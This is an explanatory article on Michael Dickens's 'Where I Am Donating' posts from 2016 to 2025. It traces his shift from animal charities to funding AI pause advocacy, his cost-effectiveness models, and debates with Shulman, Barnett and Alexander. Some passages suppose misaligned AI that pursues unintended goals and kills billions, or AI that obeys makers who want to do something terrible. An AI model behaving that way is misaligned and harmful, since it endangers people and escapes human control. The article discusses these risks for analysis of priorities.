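# Michael Dickens's "Where I Am Donating" posts, 2016 to 2025

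## Who Michael Dickens is and how he gave before 2024

Michael Dickens is a writer and donor in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the ways of helping others that do the most good. He used to be a software developer at the payments company Affirm. He now describes his work as independent research and publishes it on his website and on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Some of it explains at length where he plans to donate.

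Michael Dickens's posts titled "Where I Am Donating" record a large change of mind. In 2016 he planned to give $20,000 to a charity that promotes alternatives to meat. In 2024, and again in 2025, he planned to give $40,000, most or all of it to PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most capable AI systems. Posts under that title exist for 2016, 2024 and 2025, but none has been found for 2017 to 2023. They build on a 2015 essay. His blog, Philosophical Multicore, is mostly about other things. In the month of his 2025 donation post, he also wrote about small protests, a caffeine experiment on himself and what would follow if ghosts were real.

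Dickens usually settles on a problem before he compares organizations, a step effective altruists call cause prioritization. He prefers neglected problems, those that get little money or effort relative to their importance. He asks how much more money an organization could use well (its room for more funding) and what a marginal donation, one added to what others already give, would change. He often gives a credence for a claim, meaning the probability he assigns to its being true.

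### The 2015 essay

*My Cause Selection* (Dickens, 2015) begins with what Dickens values. He posted the essay on 15 September 2015, after about 100 hours of work. Around the same time, he ran a "blogging carnival" in which other people submitted essays on cause selection (Dickens, 2015, *Cause Selection Blogging Carnival Conclusion*).

He is a hedonistic utilitarian, which means he thinks that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter in themselves, whoever has them, and that the best act is the one that leaves the best balance of them. The evidence had persuaded him that chickens, pigs and probably fish feel pain. He was less sure about insects, and he was willing to count computer simulations of sentient beings. In reply to a question in the comments, he gave about a 50% chance that a factory farm is as bad for a chicken as it would be for a human, and about a 25% chance that it is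 as bad for a fish. He discounts the welfare of beings in the far future only by the chance that they never exist. He admitted some doubt about utilitarianism, but he wasn't swayed by thought experiments in which it gives strange answers, because human intuitions about physics are often wrong too.

Dickens had recently come to the view, now called longtermism, that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present choices. The argument for it is that if future beings count in full and there may be enormous numbers of them, almost everything of value lies ahead. Dickens had earlier supported charities with good evidence of near-term results, but conversations with Carl Shulman, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and others had changed his mind.

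Dickens took seriously an objection from Jeff Kaufman, another effective altruist writer, and quoted it at length. Kaufman argued that people succeed when they have good feedback, and that work on AI risk has almost none, so researchers could prove the theorems they set out to prove and win the respect of mathematicians without ever finding out that the theorems were irrelevant. Dickens responded that he would fund a far-future charity only if it showed signs of competence, such as able leadership or success at its short-term goals. This only partly answers Kaufman, who worried that the short-term goals might be the wrong ones.

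Dickens ranked AI first among global catastrophic risks (dangers on the scale of civilization), in which he included existential risks (human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's future). In 2015 he guessed that dangerous AI was at least two decades away, and that a solid theory of how to make it safe would take longer than that. He favored the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does mathematical research on the problem. He had reservations because almost nobody outside MIRI cited its papers and few respected AI researchers endorsed it.

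Most work on AI safety aims to prevent misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Dickens also had a worry that was unusual in the field, that an AI that did what its makers intended could be bad for animals. Most people give animals little weight, so a powerful AI that had learned current human values might do the same, and could even spread wild animal suffering throughout the universe. He thought this less likely than not, but a substantial concern, and he counted it against the Future of Life Institute, another AI safety organization, that some of its grants paid for research on inferring human values. He also looked up what MIRI's staff thought about animals. Nate Soares, its director, agreed with him that encoding present human values would be a mistake, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, its founder, did not believe that animals matter morally at all. The worry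 did not turn Dickens against AI safety, because he had concluded in a separate essay that human survival is probably good for sentient life as a whole.

His three finalists were MIRI, Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), which researches and recommends animal charities, and Raising for Effective Giving (REG), which persuades poker players to donate. MIRI had the strongest case for having an enormous effect. ACE would teach donors more, and with a budget of about $150,000 a year, it was more short of money. REG raised money for both of them, among others. To estimate the value of this fundraising, Dickens took the donations REG raised in the year to June 2015 and weighted each dollar by how much good he thought the recipient did, once assuming that AI safety is the best cause and once assuming that animal welfare is.

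| Recipient of the money REG raised | Raised ($ thousands) | Weight if AI safety is best | Weight if animal welfare is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBS Switzerland, REG's parent body | 178 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| ACE | 25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Groups promoting vegetarianism | 100 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Speculative groups concerned with animals | 45 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| MIRI | 53 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Others, mostly global poverty charities | 216 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
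| Total (weighted in the last two columns) | 617 | 156 | 145 |

He assumed that REG had spent about $100,000 so far. That made a dollar given to REG worth about $1.56 given to MIRI on the AI assumption, or about $1.45 given to ACE on the animal one. He chose REG because he could not tell which cause was better, and a gift to REG was worth more than a direct gift under either assumption.

The margin depends on the weights. REG raised only $53,000 for MIRI, about half of what REG spent, so a donor who was sure of MIRI and cared little for the rest of the list would have done better to give to MIRI directly. Dickens said that he could construct an argument that MIRI was a thousand times better than anything else on the list, but that he kept the weights close together because he did not trust such arguments. He also quoted a fundraising ratio of 10 to 1 for REG in 2014, and wrote that he would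 probably not donate if it fell to 5 to 1 unless more of the money went to far-future charities. The totals in his own table, divided by the expenses he assumed, give a ratio of about 6 to 1.

Dickens gave his whole donation budget for the year to REG but did not say how much it was. In *Where I Am Donating in 2016*, Dickens (2016) reported that the previous year's essay had also persuaded readers to give about $40,000 to the charities he favored, which may be more than he gave himself.

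### A model for comparing causes

By then he had replaced the hand-made table with a spreadsheet, and then a web app, for comparing any cause with any other. *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection* sets out the method. Dickens wanted to fix a flaw in ordinary cost-effectiveness estimates, which don't give more weight to numbers backed by good evidence. As a result, a wild guess about the distant future can easily outrank a careful measurement of something smaller.

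The model first makes a rough estimate of the good done per dollar. For each uncertain input, the user enters a low and a high figure, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between them. The model combines the inputs into the estimate and uses the widths of the ranges to calculate how uncertain the estimate is.

The next step is a prior, a distribution describing how effective interventions of this kind tend to be, set before looking at the particular case. Dickens set the direct effects of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, at 1 and measured everything else against them. He put the middle of his prior at 10 for animal advocacy and at 100 for attempts to influence the far future. The prior was log-normal, a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies rather than adds, which made extremely large effects extremely improbable.

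Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then combines the estimate with the prior into a posterior, and the charity with the highest expected value after this correction wins. The effect is easiest to see in logarithms. If the prior has midpoint *p* and spread *s*, and the estimate has midpoint *e* and spread *t*, the midpoint of the posterior is

*p* + *k*(*e* − *p*), where *k* = *s*² / (*s*² + *t*²).

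The less certain the estimate, the larger *t*, the smaller *k*, and the closer the result stays to the prior.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. If the prior is centered on 1 with a spread of one power of ten, an estimate of 10,000 with the same spread comes down to 100. An estimate of 1,000,000 with a spread of two powers of ten comes down to about 16, even though it started a hundred times higher.

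The correction affected AI safety in much the same way. Its raw estimate was about a hundred times that of animal advocacy, but far less certain. After the correction, animal advocacy was estimated at about 20,000 times the direct effects of GiveDirectly, and AI safety research at about 10,000 times. Dickens had not expected this, and found it intuitively wrong that work meant to spare farm animals could do more for the far future than work on existential risk. But he had chosen the inputs with care, and thought it would be silly to build a model and then ignore it.

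A factor of two is a small difference when the estimates range over many powers of ten. In June 2016 he found a simple arithmetic error in another estimate, for the value of persuading AI researchers to care about animals. The error had put that work at the top of the ranking, with an estimate of 100,000. After the correction, it ranked slightly below AI safety research.

### The 2016 post and the Good Food Institute

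In his donation plan for 2016, published on 1 November, Dickens considered only animal charities. He had not settled which cause to put first, and wrote that he could think of plenty of good reasons to prioritize existential risk. In 2015 he had studied charities across many causes, hoping this would help him choose between the causes, but it had not. So in 2016 he picked the cause early, and spent about 40 hours on the whole process. He added that he would probably still have chosen MIRI if he had wanted to fund work on global catastrophic risk.

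ACE and REG were finalists again, along with Mercy for Animals and the Good Food Institute (GFI). Mercy for Animals was the safe choice, a conventional advocacy group that ACE already recommended. GFI was new. According to ACE's *The Good Food Institute* (2016), it looked for entrepreneurs and scientists to start companies making plant-based meat or cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells without slaughter. It also gave those companies business, legal and scientific advice and worked on policy.

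REG was still raising about ten dollars per dollar spent, and on that record alone it would probably have won. Fungibility counted against it. Its parent body, by now named the Effective Altruism Foundation, paid part of its costs and could pay less whenever an outsider paid more, so a gift to REG could in effect be a gift to the parent. ACE and Mercy for Animals looked about equally good to him, though ACE's effects were harder to judge. GFI was riskier than Mercy for Animals but had a much higher expected value, and it ranked first in the model.

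Dickens acknowledged that the inputs were uncertain. GFI's staff believed that several start-ups would not exist without them. He was skeptical, though he gave some weight to the meetings at which GFI had introduced founders to each other. He was encouraged that when he asked how they measured their effect, they asked whether he had any ideas. The case for a marginal donation was weaker, because GFI was good at fundraising and had raised about $1.5 million of its $2.6 million goal by mid-September. Dickens told a commenter there was a decent chance that GFI could find the rest without him, but said his money would at least save its staff some fundraising. Bruce Friedrich, GFI's head, wrote in the same discussion that it could spend about $4 million a year well.

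Much of GFI's estimated value came from making cultured meat available sooner, but researchers at Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, had concluded that cultured meat would not become cost-effective any time soon. Dickens disagreed, arguing that trained cell biologists were giving their careers to the problem and knew more about it than he or Open Philanthropy did. He also found gaps in the funder's reasoning, and said he had seen evidence whose owners were not ready to publish it. His appeal to experts is weaker than he made it sound, since most people who work on a technology already believe in it. Shulman, who consulted for Open Philanthropy, pointed out that its researchers had also heard from optimists, none of whom had convincingly explained how costs would fall.

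Dickens offered to bet. Nick Beckstead, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, bet him $1,000 at even odds that no restaurant would regularly serve cultured meat by the end of 2021. Buck Shlegeris, a friend who had reviewed the post, staked $2,800 against Dickens's $2,000 on a stricter version, which required the dish to be mainly cultured meat and cost less than $100. Commenters later reported that a restaurant in Singapore was going to sell cultured chicken for $23, and that the bet had come out in Dickens's favor. He had been right that the product would reach a menu, but the bets did not test his point of dispute with Open Philanthropy, which was whether cultured meat could compete with ordinary meat on price.

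### Carl Shulman's objection

The most damaging criticism of the post concerned the model itself. To estimate the value of cultured meat, Dickens had entered a range of 500 million to 2 billion for how many people would switch to it if they could buy it. In the web app, Shulman raised the high end to 6 billion, most of the world's population, and changed nothing else. This made the best case for GFI three times better and the worst case no worse. Yet GFI's score for direct effects fell from 9,375 to 1,855, and its score for long-run effects fell from 2.6 × 10³³ to 9.1 × 10³², enough to change which charity ranked first.

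On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the range rose modestly, from 1 billion people to about 1.7 billion. But the high end went from four to twelve times the low end, so the estimate counted as much less certain in the formula and the prior pulled it down harder. When Shulman also lowered the bottom of the range to 100 million, the direct score dropped to 138. The first change is the clearer example because the second included some bad news.

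Shulman thought the problem was Dickens's prior, which treated very large benefits as almost impossible. If astronomers could show from craters and telescope records that $100 million would pay for a system able to deflect a giant asteroid, someone using that prior would have to disbelieve them only because saving civilization would be so valuable. Shulman argued that the size of the future has no bearing on whether a telescope works or whether a scientist can grow meat in a vat.

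He also disputed the inputs. Most of GFI's long-run score came from the chance that advanced civilizations would turn their resources into bliss or misery on a vast scale, and that people who had given up meat would be more likely to choose bliss. Setting that chance to zero cut the score from 2.6 × 10³³ to 8 × 10²⁰. But a society able to settle other stars could make meat without animals even if GFI had never existed.

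Dickens replied that a wider range should generally lower a score because it makes the estimate more likely to be mistakenly high, though his model might exaggerate the effect. That is reasonable as a general rule, but it doesn't answer Shulman's example, where the range was wider only because the outlook was better. Dickens conceded that the penalty for far-future benefits was a big problem and that he did not know what to do about it. If he took far-future estimates literally, they would outweigh everything else, and people have a long record of overestimating such things. He knew of no rule that avoided both this problem and the one with the penalty. He agreed that nobody should take the model entirely seriously. He still thought its figures for direct effects were better than the raw estimates, but said he had "no idea" about the far-future figures.

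Animal advocacy's narrow lead over AI safety a few months before had depended on those figures, so the numerical argument for his choice of cause was largely gone. He had other reasons for the choice, including a belief that attempts to spread good values get better feedback than attempts to prevent catastrophes.

When Dickens pressed Shulman to say what he would do instead, Shulman recommended that different people do separate cost-effectiveness analyses using different methods. He said they should set priors on ordinary questions with a track record, such as how often start-ups or research programs succeed, and account for the value of the long-run future in a separate step. Dickens said this was exactly the sort of thing he had been looking for, but he did not change the gift.

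### From 2017 to 2023

Dickens donated to GFI later than planned. In *Where Some People Donated in 2017*, he corrected the date of the donation from 2016 to early 2017. The round-up mentions no other gift of his for 2017.

There is little record of his giving after that. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024) he recalled that for a while he had given to animal organizations that looked good from a longtermist point of view. He named the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies long-term social change, particularly how people come to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings. It suited a donor who cared about both animals and the far future, and who distrusted people working on human extinction because they were often indifferent to other species. More recently he had given to organizations that research cause prioritization itself, such as the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford.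 He described this as a way to avoid thinking about the question himself by paying other people to do it. He did not state dates or amounts for these donations.

Between late 2020 and 2022, Dickens wrote many Forum posts on how donors should invest, which providers of donor-advised funds (accounts that hold money set aside for charity) to use, and whether to give now or later. In August 2021, he asked how the expected arrival of advanced AI should affect that timing. Nearly all of these posts were about how and when to give. He returned to where to give in November 2024, and by then he thought that emotion, as well as argument, had kept him from funding work on existential risk.

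## Why he turned to AI policy and a pause in 2024

Dickens had worried about existential risk for more than a decade without ever giving money directly to reduce it. He explained in *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, published that November, that he disliked the cause. So many animals were suffering that working on anything else felt irresponsible to him. He had long distrusted a field that often disregarded animals, and he found it distasteful that people talked about "human extinction" as if no other species existed. Jeff Kaufman commented that most of the people he knew in the field thought animal welfare was quite important, and that most of those whose diets he knew were at least vegetarian.

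Dickens said he had mostly not changed his mind and had only stopped basing his decisions on this distaste. He gave one exception in a footnote. He used to think AI policy advocacy, meaning attempts to get laws or rules adopted, was very unlikely to work, and he now gave it a reasonable chance. His P(doom), the probability he assigned to a catastrophe caused by AI, had not really gone up. But the danger felt more real to him, and he now thought misaligned AI was his most likely cause of death. He recognized that fear of dying might now bias him toward overrating the risk, just as distaste might once have made him underrate it, and he asked how he would know.

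### From animals to AI policy

Dickens first compared existential risk with work to make the far future good for animals and other non-human beings. He was 95% confident that the latter is important and 99% confident that it is far more neglected than existential risk. But he gave a 75% chance that work on existential risk does more good per dollar when both have the same funding, and a 65% chance at their actual funding. He favored existential risk because he thought non-human beings would probably fare well if people managed to build a friendly AI.

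In 2015 he had worried that an AI with ordinary human values would be terrible for animals. He still has some of that worry. In *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general* (Dickens, 2026), he estimated a 70% chance that an aligned AI would be good for animals by default. Vinding (2024) argues in *Thoughts on AI pause* that a future under human control could also contain severe suffering, so it is unclear whether someone focused on suffering should prefer it.

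In *My Donations 2023*, Abramovitch (2023) wrote that he gave to animal welfare because he thought it was greatly neglected. He also doubted that many existential risk organizations were short of funds. Dickens basically agreed, but thought that those that were short of funds were among the most promising.

He was 70% confident in prioritizing existential risk over research into cause prioritization, which he had been funding. He thought that fully aligning an AI requires answers to some deep questions in ethics, but that without alignment humanity would die out before finding them. A mostly friendly AI might help people work out the rest, he thought, whereas researchers were unlikely to settle the philosophy before artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, no matter how much funding they received.

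He thought AI was clearly the largest existential risk. He was 95% confident that engineered pandemics are considerably less likely than AI to cause extinction, and 85% confident that the same is true of nuclear war. He was 90% confident that climate change is not a serious existential threat.

Finally, he was 80% confident that policy was a better choice than technical research. He did not see how researchers would solve alignment in time. They might succeed if AGI proves much harder to build than it looks, or alignment much easier, but a donation can't change either. He had once hoped that technical research would grow quickly enough as the danger became obvious, but he no longer did. He did not claim to be an expert in AI, having taken three university classes on it and earned below-average grades.

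If these judgments were independent, the chance that he was right in all of the last three comparisons, with animal work, prioritization research and technical research, would be about 36% (0.65 × 0.70 × 0.80). The case for AI policy was therefore much less certain than any one of its steps, but this is no reason to reject the conclusion, since a donor only needs the best option available.

### SB 1047 as evidence

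Dickens's main example of political will was SB 1047, a California bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers to be able to shut down the models they controlled and to give safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate passed it 30 to 9. Dickens cited a poll in which supporters outnumbered opponents by 2.5 to 1. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

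The votes are good evidence that legislators will back safety rules over industry objections. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) described staunch resistance from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. The votes are weaker evidence that legislators would back a pause, a halt to the development of the most advanced AI. SB 1047 would have let companies keep training larger models if they followed safety plans, and Newsom still vetoed it. He signed a narrower law, SB 53, a year later, and New York's governor signed a similar one in December 2025. Both laws are mainly about transparency and reporting, and neither requires companies to slow down.

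### A model of research and policy

Dickens also built a rough model to compare donations to technical research with donations to policy. It treats a donation like a vote, which changes an election only if the other votes are tied. Suppose solving alignment costs *C*, everyone else will spend *S* in total, and a donor adds *d*. The donation makes the difference only if

*S* < *C* ≤ *S* + *d*.

A donation to research changes nothing if spending will fall far short of the cost or far exceed it. Its value therefore depends on how likely spending is to end up close to the cost.

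Dickens's median guesses were that solving alignment would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion. He was very unsure of both figures, and his ranges overlapped a great deal on a logarithmic scale. With ordinary bell curves around the same figures, the chance of making a difference would have been negligible. In his model, policy donations were about three times as cost-effective as research donations. More pessimistic inputs raised that ratio above 1,000, but research was more cost-effective if the chance of solving alignment without government intervention was close to 50%.

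Dickens called the numbers made up and said he had chosen policy before he built the model. If the model's result had contradicted that choice, he would have changed the model, and he would have changed his mind only if he could find no reasonable way to make it fit. The threefold advantage is therefore not independent support for his choice, though the model helps show which beliefs the choice depends on.

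One of them is how little alignment might cost. Dickens modeled the cost as a log-normal distribution, with a 25% chance that it is below $1 billion and a 25% chance that it is above $1 trillion. He wrote that raising the lower quartile to $10 billion cuts the value of research to about zero. The quartiles alone do not produce that result. The change lowers the probability density of the cost at $1 billion, his guess for total spending, only from about 0.14 to 0.11 per factor of ten. At $100 million, it lowers the density by nearly two thirds, which still leaves it well above zero.

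The likely explanation is that $1 billion and $1 trillion were the ends of the range in his model. Dickens described the cost that way in his 2026 model, with 75% of the probability above $32 billion. If the probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale on each side of that figure, the median is $100 billion, which matches his 2024 guess. If $1 billion and $1 trillion were instead the quartiles of a log-normal distribution, as he stated, the median would be only $32 billion. If the range has a hard lower end, raising it to $10 billion excludes every case in which alignment costs about as much as he expected the world to spend.

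So the value of research in the model depends on a small chance that alignment is cheap, and that chance is very hard to estimate. In the 2026 model, Dickens stopped trying to calculate the chance of tipping the outcome because it "made the math weird", and instead gave every dollar proportional credit.

A later post, *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, reaches a similar preference without guessing the cost of alignment. It argues that AI companies fund safety research until spending more would no longer pay off commercially, so outsiders who do the same kind of research change little. Policy advocacy can change more, but so can more ambitious technical work, which Dickens groups with other technical research in his comparison.

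### Slowing AI or advancing it

Dickens was wary of working against people who shared most of his values, so he considered several disputes within AI policy before taking sides. The largest was whether to slow AI or to advance it alongside safety research, and he was 85% confident that slowing it was better.

Dickens thought the best argument for advancing AI was that if others slowed down, China or a company that cared less about safety would build advanced AI first. He was 90% confident that this argument was wrong. China was behind and seemed less interested in racing, and treaties had worked fairly well for nuclear weapons. He also argued that it rarely matters who wins the race. If alignment is hard, everyone dies no matter who builds the AI, and if the AI is fully aligned, it will refuse to help its makers take over the world. On this view, the winner matters if the AI obeys its makers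 even when they want to do something terrible. Dickens called this case narrow, but it deserves more weight than he gave it because many companies and governments would want an obedient AI.

Others argue that safety researchers need advanced models to study. According to *Why I'm not doing PauseAI*, stopping now would leave them with philosophy unconnected to real systems. Dickens was 90% confident that companies could learn nearly as much from models three quarters as good as the best, and 98% confident that they could arrange to study one another's models. Researchers could still study existing models during a pause, but his reply is weaker if the most dangerous behavior appears only in more capable ones.

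Another worry is that computer chips would keep improving during a pause, so AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended (a "hardware overhang"). Dickens replied that a pause would reduce demand for chips and so slow their development too.

A pause would also delay the benefits of advanced AI, which could cure diseases and make people much richer. Dickens thought these benefits could justify the risk only for someone whose P(doom) is below about 0.1%, or who cares little about future generations. People alive now would lose some years of benefits in a delay, while extinction would prevent all future generations from living.

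Matthew Barnett, a researcher who studies AI progress, challenged that reasoning in the comments. He argued that a utilitarian has no strong reason to prefer delaying AI if misaligned AIs would be conscious and could have good lives, and if it makes no moral difference whether the future belongs to humans or to digital minds. In that case, AI that comes soon may kill billions of people, but the AIs would then build a flourishing civilization. If AI comes decades later, billions of people whom earlier AI might have saved will die of old age, and the far future will be about equally good.

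Dickens is a utilitarian and had written in 2015 that he would count simulated minds, so he could not easily reject the moral premise. He said the argument was better than any he had considered in that part of the post, but thought a misaligned AI was quite unlikely to create a utopia. He reasoned that animals evolved happiness because it was useful to them, but AI did not evolve. An AI with some other goal would therefore have no reason to fill the world with happy minds. Barnett answered that training by reward resembles animal learning in important ways, and that AIs might well care about their own experiences among other things. Dickens admitted that he had not examined the standard view closely.

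Neither of them had much evidence about what such an AI would feel. But Barnett's argument works only if the two futures are almost equally good. If the AI's civilization were expected to be even 10% worse than a human one, the loss over millions of years would far outweigh the benefits of having AI a few decades sooner.

### Coarse rules now or careful rules later

Dickens wanted rules quickly, even if they were crude. He thought waiting for better ones wasn't worth even one extra percentage point of extinction risk, because rules that stifle the economy are less than 1% as bad as extinction. He noted that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, thought human-level AI could arrive within one or two years. He also doubted that careful rules were possible yet, since the ideal rule would allow aligned AI and ban misaligned AI, and nobody knew how to tell them apart.

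For similar reasons, he preferred advocacy to policy research. He was 70% confident that the gap between no regulation and mediocre regulation is bigger than the gap between mediocre and good regulation.

California Governor Newsom made the best case on the other side in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones could be just as dangerous, and that the public might then think the problem was under control. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger TheZvi argued that rules have to apply while companies are developing a system, because nobody can enforce limits on what people do with it afterwards. This is a good reason to regulate development, but it does not fully answer Newsom's point about small models. A rule based on size needs regular revision if smaller models become more capable. Dickens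 also took seriously the concern that strict rules could be hard to lift once AI is safe, but he thought the risk was worth taking.

### Opposing AI companies or working with them

Dickens was 80% confident that, on the margin, it is better to work against AI companies than with them, though he called his evidence weak. Most of it concerned OpenAI. The company had promised a fifth of its computing power to alignment research, but the team's leaders complained that they never received it, and OpenAI later disbanded the team. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million for a seat on its board. The board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned and the board members most concerned about safety lost their seats. Dickens accepted that advocates might lose a political fight with the companies, which is the usual argument for cooperating, but he thought they would certainly lose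 if they let the companies choose their own regulations.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, objected that Dickens had collected only the failures. He argued that much of the good in history came from people who gained power inside institutions. Abraham Lincoln helped end slavery by winning office in a government that enforced it, and Jimmy Carter won racist votes in Georgia before turning against segregation as governor. Alexander also doubted that the world would be safer if people worried about alignment had never founded AI companies, because he thought others would have built the same technology one to five years later, with less concern for safety.

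Alexander worried most about losing the goodwill of AI companies. He imagined OpenAI's leaders deciding, during very rapid AI progress, whether to put 10% or 20% of their AI systems to work on alignment. If they saw alignment as their political enemies' cause, they might choose the lower figure, and several laws like SB 1047 might not make up for the difference. He preferred to prepare for a later pause campaign, when the danger would be more obvious and companies could put their AI systems to work on alignment during the pause.

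Dickens conceded the historical point and said that Alexander had moved him "toward greater uncertainty". But he thought the scenario required alignment to be basically easy, progress to be gradual, and company leaders to be open to persuasion. Alexander accepted the assumption of gradual progress and thought leaders were obviously open to persuasion, since companies already have alignment teams and must decide how much to give them. He thought the real question about alignment's difficulty was whether thousands of AI systems could solve what human researchers can't.

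Dickens also admitted that he did not expect pause protests to work, and was "just trying to pick whichever bad plan seems the least bad". That is consistent with his model, in which a small chance of success can be worth a lot. But it makes Alexander's point about goodwill more important, because a campaign that will probably fail can still make AI companies more hostile.

### Open advocacy or quiet influence

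Dickens saw a similar trap in politics, where people gather influence to use later and then never use it. He cited James C. Thomson's 1968 article on the Vietnam War, which described officials who kept putting off dissent until they had a stronger position. He preferred that advocates say openly that they fear extinction. He thought honesty favors people with good arguments, while power is equally useful to everyone.

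A commenter called Camille pointed out that officials often speak in careful, empty-sounding language in public and more frankly in private, so a good policy organization may look useless from outside. Dickens asked why he should trust claims about an organization's private work when its public work was poor. He cited the widely signed 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause as evidence that openness works. David Manheim, another commenter, replied that the letter was an example of the indirect messaging Dickens opposed. Dickens reread it, found that it never used the word "extinction", and agreed that a later one-sentence statement on AI risk would have been a better example.

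### A pause or voluntary scaling policies

Some AI companies have responsible scaling policies, which are promises to add safeguards or stop if their models reach certain dangerous abilities. Dickens wrote a long attack on these policies and then deleted it, because he found that their leading supporters also thought a full pause would be better and only doubted that it was feasible. The remaining disagreement was about the downsides of a pause, such as the hardware overhang and competition with China, and about whether companies would keep their promises.

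A badly designed pause could be worse than none. *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing and scaling policies, gives the example of a pause by executive order that is patchily enforced, doesn't affect hardware or algorithms, and would probably be overturned by the next administration. Its author was not confident about this, but Dickens's case for a pause depends on getting one that lasts and that companies obey.

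Dickens noted in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose* (2026) that companies often retract non-binding commitments when development speeds up. Protesters in San Francisco have since asked the head of every major AI company to promise to pause if all the others credibly do the same (Sloan, 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*).

### How likely and how soon

Dickens gave his overall probabilities only when Vasco Grilo, another writer on the Forum, asked for them, and he said they were off the cuff. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 30%, or 75% if humanity "doesn't get its act together". These figures imply at least a 60% chance that humanity does get its act together, which is surprisingly hopeful given that he expected neither alignment research nor pause protests to succeed.

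Dickens also guessed, mostly deferring to forecasters, that superintelligent AI had perhaps a 20% chance of arriving within ten years. Grilo multiplied this by the 30% to get a 6% chance of extinction in that time, and put his own estimate below one in a million. He argued that small wars are much more common than large ones, so a 6% chance that everyone dies would imply an impossibly high chance that a tenth of humanity dies. Dickens replied that wars were a poor guide because a superintelligent AI would probably kill either everyone or no one.

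In the post, Dickens called transformative AI, which would change society on a vast scale, unlikely within five years but not unthinkable. Amodei thinks human-level AI could arrive much sooner, in one or two years. If Amodei is closer to the truth, Dickens's 20% estimate was probably too low. An earlier arrival would strengthen his case for acting quickly but leave a pause campaign very little time to succeed.

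## How he compared 28 organizations in 2024

Dickens had settled on AI policy and would have liked an expert grantmaker to choose the organization, but he found none that suited him. Most funds focused on technical research. Manifund, a website where projects raise money, had six people making grants, but three of them worked or had worked at AI companies, so he was reluctant to trust their judgment. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, had up-to-date recommendations on AI policy, but he discovered them only after doing much of the work himself. Its seven recommendations included his three least favorite organizations. He thought Founders Pledge cared too much about reputation and about building influence to use later.

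Dickens listed every group he could find that worked on AI policy and reviewed 28 of them himself. He called himself "not qualified" to do this in one part of the post and "qualified enough" in another. He explained that he used to defer to people with better social skills, but they had expected talk of extinction to put the public off, and polls suggested it didn't.

### One to two hours each

Dickens spent one to two hours on each organization, mostly reading what it had published. He stopped as soon as he found a reason not to donate, so the lower tiers of his ranking are less reliable than the top, and he said he had not thought very hard about them. He did not send the organizations drafts to check. He disclosed that he had friends at Palisade Research and at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and that he knew people at several other groups, including PauseAI.

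| Tier | Organizations |
|---|---|
| Top candidates, in order | AI Safety and Governance Fund, PauseAI US, Center for AI Policy, Palisade Research, MIRI |
| Good, but not short of money | Center for AI Safety, Future of Life Institute |
| Would fund with more money | ControlAI, Existential Risk Observatory, Lightcone Infrastructure, PauseAI Global, Sentinel |
| Would fund with a lot more money, but perhaps after groups in other causes | AI Policy Institute, CEEALAR (which houses people working on AI safety), Center for Human-Compatible AI, Manifund |
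| Might fund with a lot more money | METR, CivAI, AI Standards Lab, Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Centre for Long-Term Policy, Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) |
| Would not fund | Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Center for Security and Emerging Technology, The Future Society, Horizon Institute for Public Service, Stop AI |

For the top of his list, he looked for groups that try to persuade policy-makers, prioritize existential risk over lesser AI problems, work on US policy and need money. Most of the organizations did not focus on existential risk. The US requirement ruled out ControlAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, which is based in the Netherlands. He admired the Center for AI Safety, which had drafted the first version of SB 1047, and the Future of Life Institute, but neither needed his money. The Center for AI Safety had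 received $9 million from Open Philanthropy, and the Future of Life Institute had a $400 million endowment. Only PauseAI US, the Center for AI Policy and Palisade met all four criteria.

He rejected the bottom five for different reasons. Stop AI wanted a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence and blocked traffic to get attention, and he thought its founders could not explain why that would work. The Horizon Institute places people in government offices and think tanks. Dickens looked at six pieces of work by its fellows and judged three perhaps marginally useful, one irrelevant and two likely harmful. Based on this small sample, he gave a 55% chance that the world would be better off without Horizon.

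### The top five

The AI Safety and Governance Fund ranked first even though it did not meet all four tests. It was essentially one man, Mikhail Samin, who planned to buy online ads about the danger from AI to test which messages worked best. Dickens thought the results could improve many later campaigns at little cost, but said the Fund would drop quickly in his ranking if it received more money.

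On its Manifund page, the Fund reported that 3% to 5% of people who saw its Reddit ads clicked on them, about ten times the site's benchmark, and that each click cost about 10 cents. Around 75% of the votes on the ads were upvotes. But the Fund did not know how many readers changed their minds in the long run, and said it would need a larger budget to measure that. Dickens hoped to learn which arguments build support for regulation, but clicks only measure which ads attract attention.

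PauseAI US came second. It organizes protests, helps volunteers write to Congress and had one lobbyist. Dickens thought there was a 60% chance that persuading policy-makers would do more good than campaigning among the public if both had similar funding. He would still rather give additional money to protests, because they had so little and because large funders especially disliked them. He ranked PauseAI US above its sister organization, PauseAI Global, because most major AI companies have their headquarters in the United States.

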